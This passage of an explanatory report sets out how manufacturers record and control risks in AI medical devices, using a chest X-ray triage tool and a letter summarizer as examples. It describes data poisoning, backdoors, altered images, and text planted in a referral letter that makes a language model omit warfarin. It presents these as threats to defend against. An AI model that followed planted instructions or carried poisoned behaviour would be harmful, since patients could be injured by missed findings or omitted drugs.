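The rate of label noise is easier to estimate than the likelihood of a deliberate attack. If experts re-read 500 randomly chosen films and find 15 wrong labels, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 5%. Re-reading four times as many films would roughly halve the interval's width. The manufacturer can use this estimate, together with a retraining test on planted errors, to estimate the first of the two probabilities.

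Although upcoding is deliberate, auditors can estimate how common it is because many people do it regularly for the same reason. They can compare a random sample of claims with the patients' notes. The estimate will hold until insurers change their rules or billers get better software. Sampling can't be used to estimate the risk from a single insider with a grudge, because there is no set of similar cases to draw from.

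## How are these hazards recorded and controlled in a risk file?

In a risk file, the manufacturer records how each hazard could lead from its cause to an injury, along with an estimate of the risk, the controls, and evidence that the controls work. Manipulated films and wrong labels can be recorded in the same way, but their entries are harder to fill in because the standards name these hazards but set no limit on wrong labels, and nobody can say how often attacks will occur. The manufacturer has to set its own limits and justify them to a regulator.

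### The steps of ISO 14971

Work on the file starts before there is a device to analyse. ISO 14971 requires top management to set a policy on which risks are acceptable, and the manufacturer's plan turns that policy into criteria for the product. The standard contains no numerical limits. Suppose the manufacturer of the triage device allows at most 0.1 serious injuries per hospital-year from any one cause. (This limit is illustrative, as are all the device's injury rates below.)

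The final draft of ISO's machine-learning guidance (ISO, 2026) separates this kind of criterion from a performance target such as 90% sensitivity. A device could meet its target and still be unsafe if the few films it missed showed the largest collapses. The draft recommends fixing performance targets at the start so that test results don't influence them.

The draft also lists the people a risk team needs, including experts in machine learning, computer networks, software testing, usability and clinical work. The clinical expert matters most for labels, because a radiologist who saw "appearances unchanged" recorded as negative would ask what the earlier film showed, while a programmer would have no reason to question it.

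In the risk analysis, the team describes the intended use and foreseeable misuse, and works out how each hazard could harm a patient. For ordinary misses, the rates assumed earlier gave 60 unflagged pneumothoraces and 0.3 serious injuries a year at a hospital that takes 300 films a day. In the risk evaluation, the team compares this estimate with the criterion. Since 0.3 is above the criterion of 0.1, the manufacturer has to add a control.

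ISO 14971 ranks controls in order of priority: a safer design, then protective measures in the device or its manufacture, then information and training for users. In the triage device, a safer design could bring every film to the radiologist within an hour, whatever its score. A signature check that detects altered films is a protective measure, and a note in the manual that the device can miss thin rims of air is information. Information comes last because it leaves the device unchanged and depends on a busy person remembering it.

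Suppose that, with the one-hour limit, one in fifty missed patients goes untreated for a dangerously long time, instead of one in ten. The 60 misses would then cause about 0.06 serious injuries a year, which meets the criterion. The limit also reduces the harm from attacks.

The manufacturer then has to verify that the control is in the finished product and that it reduces the risk. A control can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. For example, a software test may confirm that an overdue film moves to the front of the queue after 60 minutes, while a trial on a night with one radiologist shows that nobody opens it for another two hours.

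If the residual risk is still too high and no further control is practicable, the manufacturer can weigh it against the medical benefit. Suppose reading films in order of arrival leaves 55 pneumothorax patients a year waiting dangerously long, and the device without the one-hour limit cuts this to six. Even at 0.3 serious injuries a year, the device would do much more good than harm. In Europe, the manufacturer still couldn't leave out the limit on that basis, because the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk.

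Before release, the manufacturer also judges all the residual risks together. Twenty causes that each led to 0.09 injuries a year would all pass the criterion individually, but together they would injure almost two patients a year at every hospital.

### Passing threats between the security and safety files

Security has its own risk process, partly because a manufacturer has to prevent theft of patient records even though it may injure nobody, and partly because security specialists score exploitability instead of estimating the probability of harm. The usual standard is ANSI/AAMI SW96 (2023), from the US Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI). Its steps parallel those of ISO 14971, and findings from each process feed into the other.

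Suppose the security team discovers that films travel unencrypted from the archive to the triage device. The team records the weakness, scores it, and asks whether anyone could use it to hurt a patient. An attacker could alter a film so that the device misses a collapsed lung, so the team passes this threat to the safety file, where it becomes another cause of a missed flag. An attacker could also copy films from the same link, but that threat stays in the security file as a privacy risk.

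The exchange continues when the manufacturer adds digital signatures as a control. An attacker might steal the signing keys, so they go into the security file. Signatures can also fail without an attack. If the device's certificate expires, the device may reject every film that arrives afterwards. That hazard goes back to the safety file, even though a security measure created it.

AAMI's *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning* (2025), known as CR515, adds threats specific to machine learning. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, written by lawyers who advise device makers, CR515 supplements SW96 and describes 15 types of threat, including poisoning, evasion, extraction of private training data from a model, compromised software libraries, and manipulation of a model's output. Output manipulation would cover a rewritten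 result file, which NIST's taxonomy leaves out.

AAMI published CR515 in June 2025 as a short consensus report because a full standard would have taken too long, and the FDA has since added it to its database of recognized standards (AAMI, 2026). Recognition lets a manufacturer cite the report in an application but doesn't require anyone to follow it. CR515 deals with threats, so a manufacturer needs other guidance for accidental labelling errors.

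### Guidance on machine-learning hazards

AAMI first wrote that guidance as a consensus report, CR34971, then developed it with the British Standards Institution (BSI) into a longer guide, TIR34971. The British edition, BSI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023), took effect in May 2023. It points out that risk teams usually learn about hazards from experience with similar devices, which may not exist for machine learning, so a team may miss a hazard. Adversarial inputs are particularly easy to miss because a search through past complaints would probably find none.

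ISO/TS 24971-2, which ISO published in June 2026, builds on the guide TIR34971. Neither document changes the process in ISO 14971. NSF considers a 15-row table the most useful part of ISO/TS 24971-2 and says it is much fuller than the equivalent table in TIR34971. The table links hazards to sequences of events, hazardous situations, harms and possible controls, and covers topics such as data quality, overfitting, bias, data storage and overtrust.

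NSF mainly criticizes the specification for listing problems without explaining how to measure them. For example, a manufacturer learns that unreliable labels are a hazard, but not how to measure reliability or what result would be good enough. NSF accepts that this may be appropriate for such a document, and no single limit would suit every device. But ISO could have recommended particular measures, such as separate error rates for positive and negative labels.

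The specification also excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. A document can cover a category and leave out part of it, so NSF goes too far in calling this exclusion self-contradictory because such models also fit the specification's definition of machine learning. NSF is more convincing about borderline products, such as a language model that can only answer yes or no. Their manufacturers have to decide whether the specification applies and justify the decision in the risk file.

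ISO 14971 still applies to a medical device built on a language model, despite the exclusion. TIR34971 also remains useful for such devices because its stated scope has no similar exclusion.

### Law, guidance and drafts

In the United States, section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is the binding rule on these attacks. It requires makers of "cyber devices" (broadly, devices with software that can connect to the internet) to show that they have a process for keeping the device secure and a plan for handling weaknesses found after release. Hogan Lovells reports that the FDA also asks detailed security questions about products that don't connect to the internet, including some with only a USB port.

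FDA guidance describes what the agency recommends, but a manufacturer may meet the law in another way. The current guidance on cybersecurity in applications dates from February 2026. Hogan Lovells lists what the 2025 edition called for, including a security risk report, a threat model that covers AI, and results from penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in. A manufacturer should check that list against the newer edition.

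The FDA's January 2025 guidance on AI-enabled devices is still a draft. The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on its B-list, for topics the agency will finish if resources permit. That fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026, and there is no sign of a final version.

The FDA's draft guidance covers both labels and attacks. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* (2025) reports that the agency asks manufacturers to explain how they annotated their data and set the reference standard. Such an explanation would supply information about training labels that Milvue's public summary lacks. For risk assessment, the draft still refers to CR34971, which is two versions behind the ISO specification. The FDA also warns in the draft that someone could manipulate data to make a model's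 performance drift, according to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* (2025).

The draft isn't binding, but it may already affect reviews. Hogan Lovells says it has seen a "dramatic increase" in FDA questions about AI security, including data poisoning, since the draft and CR515 appeared. The firm gives no numbers and sells advice on answering such questions, so this is only modest evidence.

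European law is more explicit. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level, and to have suitable measures against poisoned data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 10 also covers accidental errors by requiring training and test data to be as free of errors as possible. Neither article sets a numerical limit.

According to Taylor Wessing, a law firm, a medical device with AI is automatically high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale. That covers most such devices, and almost certainly the triage device. The European Parliament had proposed removing medical devices from the Act's direct requirements, but the final law did this only for machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the obligations for medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A separate proposal from December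 2025 would make the device regulations the main framework and limit the Act's role, but it isn't law.

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a device before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new obligations, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. This exemption could discourage improvements. If a manufacturer found bad training labels in 2029 and retrained the device, it might have to bring the whole product into compliance, but leaving the fault in place would not trigger the new obligations under this rule.

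IMDRF's April 2026 draft has the least legal force. IMDRF describes it as neither regulation nor guidance, and member countries can choose how much of it to adopt. But it gives practical advice that is not in the laws, such as applying the same controls to labellers as to a manufacturer's other suppliers, and testing a model's resistance to adversarial attacks before release.

| Document | Status in October 2026 | Language-model devices |
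|---|---|---|
| US section 524B | Law in force | Covered if they are cyber devices |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Law; applies to medical devices from 2 August 2028 | Covered if an independent body has to assess them |
| ISO 14971 and SW96 | Voluntary standards | Covered |
| ISO/TS 24971-2 | Published guidance | Excluded |
| TIR34971 and CR515 | Published guidance | No exclusion in their stated scopes |
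| FDA guidance on cybersecurity | Final guidance, not binding | Covered |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft | Covered, though the FDA asked whether its advice on them was sufficient |
| IMDRF life-cycle document | Draft | Partly covered |

### Five entries in a risk file

The first four entries below are for the triage device. The fifth is for a separate product, a language model that summarizes referral letters for hospital doctors. A real file would put each entry on one line, but here each entry is split between two tables. All the numbers are illustrative.

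| Entry | Cause | Hazardous situation | Harm | Estimate before controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered image in transit | An intruder changes a film on its way to the device | A patient with a large pneumothorax waits untreated in the routine queue | The lung collapses fully and the circulation fails | Attack frequency unknown; 3 serious injuries per 100 attacked patients |
| Missed positives in training labels | A program records "appearances unchanged" as negative | A patient with a thin rim of air waits while the air builds up | As above, but less often, since some thin rims heal | 40 extra misses and 0.2 serious injuries per hospital-year |
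| Wrong test labels | The readers who set the reference standard miss the same faint collapses as the device | Patients wait untreated more often than the file predicts | As above | 0.77 serious injuries per hospital-year instead of 0.3 |
| Poisoned retraining data | Someone at a hospital that supplies films relabels thin rims as normal | After an update, such patients wait untreated at every hospital that installed it | As above, at many hospitals at once | Attack frequency unknown; 140 extra misses and 0.7 serious injuries per hospital-year if it succeeds |
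| Summary of a referral letter | Text planted in the letter makes the model leave out warfarin | A doctor relies on the summary and prescribes ibuprofen | Serious bleeding | The drug is missing from 30 of 500 summaries of letters with planted text |

The second entry assumes that 200 of the hospital's 1,100 pneumothorax films a year show only a thin rim, and that a device misses 10% of these if trained on correct labels and 30% if trained on the faulty ones. The faulty labels therefore cause 40 extra misses a year, which lead to 0.2 serious injuries at the rates of delay and harm assumed for ordinary misses. The fourth entry assumes that the poisoned update misses 80% of thin rims.

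The third estimate uses the earlier hypothetical in which Qure.ai's test measured a sensitivity of 94.5% when the true figure was 86%. At this hospital, the device would miss about 154 pneumothoraces a year rather than the 60 predicted in the risk file.

| Entry | Control | Proof that it was built | Proof that it works | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered image in transit | The X-ray machine signs each film; the device sends films with invalid signatures straight to a radiologist | An installation test shows that the check is switched on at each hospital | The device rejects all 300 films in which testers changed one pixel, and accepts 10,000 intact ones | Someone alters a film before signing or steals a key |
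| Missed positives in training labels | Radiologists relabel follow-up films from the images, and the manufacturer retrains the model | Version records link the corrected labels to the released model | Sensitivity for thin rims rises from 70% to 88% on independently labelled films | 4 extra misses and, with the one-hour limit, 0.004 serious injuries per hospital-year |
| Wrong test labels | CT scans from the same day settle labels, including those on which the device and the readers agree | The reading log shows that the CT readers never saw the device's answers | The CT readers find 19 of 20 wrong labels planted in a copy of the test set | Patients who had no CT may still have wrong labels |
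| Poisoned retraining data | The manufacturer compares old and new versions on protected test films, then releases the update to five hospitals first | Access logs show that nobody who supplies or labels training data can change the test films | The comparison exposes a trial model that testers trained on flipped labels | A backdoor whose trigger no tester has tried |
| Summary of a referral letter | Ordinary software finds the drug names in the letter and marks any that the summary leaves out | A test confirms that the warnings appear in the released version | Doctors in a simulated clinic notice 45 of 50 planted omissions | Misspelled drug names, and warnings that a doctor ignores |

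Unlike the other controls, the control on test labels corrects the estimate used to decide whether to release the device, but doesn't make the device safer. With the one-hour limit in place, the original test gives an estimate of 0.06 serious injuries a year, which is within the manufacturer's limit of 0.1. The corrected test gives 0.15, so the manufacturer has to improve the device before selling it. An error in the reference standard can therefore undermine any other line in the file that relies on the measured sensitivity.

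The first entry can't include a yearly injury rate, but the manufacturer can work out how many attacks would exceed its limit. Without controls, an attacker would have to target about three patients a year at one hospital to exceed it. With the one-hour limit, the number rises to about 17, even if the signature check fails.

A low injury rate per hospital can also be misleading. The second entry leaves 0.004 serious injuries per hospital per year, which is one every 250 years at a single hospital but two a year if 500 hospitals use the device. Since the manufacturer's mistakes reach every customer, its criteria should also limit the total number of injuries across all hospitals.

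The letter summarizer's legal status partly determines whether it needs a risk file. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA regulates only some health-care AI as medical devices. If a company sold the summarizer as an office tool, the hospital would be wise to do the risk analysis itself, because a summary that left out a blood thinner would hurt the patient just as much.

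The FDA has not decided how to assess devices of this kind. In August 2026, it issued a discussion paper on generative AI and asked for comments (FDA, 2026). According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper bases risk on what a product does, from giving information to acting alone, and on how serious the consequences of an error would be. The summarizer only gives information, but a wrong summary could be fatal, so a manufacturer that looked only at what the product does would underestimate the risk.

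The paper also suggests testing such products somewhat as hospitals assess doctors, first on knowledge and safe behaviour and then in realistic clinical conditions. This suits open-ended language better than testing a fixed list of inputs. But a model can pass a knowledge test and still follow an instruction hidden in a letter, so the tests would need to include hidden instructions.

### After release

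ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to keep collecting information once a device is in use. NSF says that under the new ISO specification, the plan should define, where relevant to safety, how often to check for drift, what should lead to retraining, and when to return to an earlier version.

The first requirement is a good log, and the IMDRF draft suggests recording inputs, outputs, software versions, times and users' actions. For the triage device, the hospital can compare each flag with the radiologist's final report, since a radiologist eventually reads every film. But if a program makes the comparison by searching reports for "pneumothorax", it will miss follow-up reports that say only "appearances unchanged". If the manufacturer labelled its training films the same way, the monitoring would overlook the same patients as the device.

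Rereading a sample of unflagged films could fill that gap, but a small sample can't rule out a large number of missed cases. If experts reread 300 unflagged films and find no pneumothorax, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all unflagged films show one. But the hospital has over 100,000 unflagged films a year, and 1% of those would be about 1,000 missed patients, roughly as many as the device finds. It makes more sense to concentrate the rereading on follow-up films and other groups where the manufacturer suspects a problem.

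Triggers for an investigation have to allow for chance. A hospital with 60 misses a year averages five a month, but it will see ten or more in about 3% of months even if nothing has changed. With 500 hospitals, a trigger at ten misses would cause about 16 false alarms a month. The IMDRF draft mentions sustained decline as a possible trigger, and requiring two months in a row with ten or more misses would cut the false alarms to about one every two months. But this trigger would be slower, taking about five months on average to respond if a hospital's misses doubled.

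Pooling results from many hospitals would reveal a general fault much sooner but could hide an attack on a single hospital, so the manufacturer needs both local and pooled checks. It should investigate some events immediately, without waiting for statistics. These include an invalid signature on a film from a machine that normally signs correctly, an unexplained change to the protected test films, and an injury to a patient. The manufacturer may also have to report an injury by law.

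Poisoning can look like drift, so investigators shouldn't assume that a gradual decline has an innocent cause. IMDRF adds that people may overlook poisoning if performance stays within specification. It also advises looking at how often clinicians override a device that appears to be working normally. If radiologists keep moving unflagged thin rims to the front by hand, they may have noticed a fault that the monthly totals don't show.

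A staged release limits the damage from a bad update. At 0.7 serious injuries per hospital-year, the poisoned update in the fourth entry would injure about 29 patients in a month if all 500 hospitals installed it together, leaving aside the one-hour limit. If only five installed it, the expected number of injuries would be about 0.3. Those five hospitals would see about 83 thin rims in the month. An unpoisoned device would miss about eight of them, and the poisoned one about 66. The manufacturer could decide in advance to withdraw the update after 25 misses, without first finding out who or what caused them.

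Returning to the old version of a system requires a working copy of that version, its settings and the data behind it. The return should also be practised, because the old version may not accept files from a newly upgraded archive. Going back can't help if the old version contains the same poison, and it brings back any faults the update had fixed.

A manufacturer may need permission to repair the model. The FDA's final guidance from August 2025 covers predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. Once the FDA has accepted a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A plan that allows retraining on more films of the same kind may not cover a new labelling method, so a manufacturer that expects to correct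 labels should include label correction in the plan from the start.

### When a control creates a new hazard

ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to check whether each control introduces new hazards or makes existing ones worse. The one-hour limit could do both. If 40 routine films reach the limit at once, they might push ahead of a film that the device has just flagged, so the queue should keep flagged films in front. An expired certificate could cause a similar problem, since every film would then go straight to a radiologist as suspect, and the device would no longer sort anything. The device should warn the hospital weeks before the certificate expires.

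Adversarial training could cause more serious injuries than it prevents. If it lowered the triage device's sensitivity by five percentage points, the hospital would have about 55 more misses a year. With the one-hour limit, these would cause about 0.055 extra serious injuries. An attacker would have to target about nine patients a year at the same hospital for the training to prevent as many injuries as it caused, even if it stopped every attack.

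Controls that rely on people weaken differently, because people tire of checking. The IMDRF draft lists alert fatigue and verification fatigue among the risks of AI-enabled devices. If the letter summarizer marks three harmless omissions in every letter, doctors will soon stop looking, and they will catch fewer omissions on a ward than the 45 out of 50 they caught in a simulated clinic. The manufacturer should repeat that test after a few months of real use.

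Investigators use monitoring logs to trace a missed film, but the logs also contain patient data that attackers may want to steal, and an intruder who can edit them could hide the effects of a poisoned update. The security team therefore adds the logs to the assets it protects.
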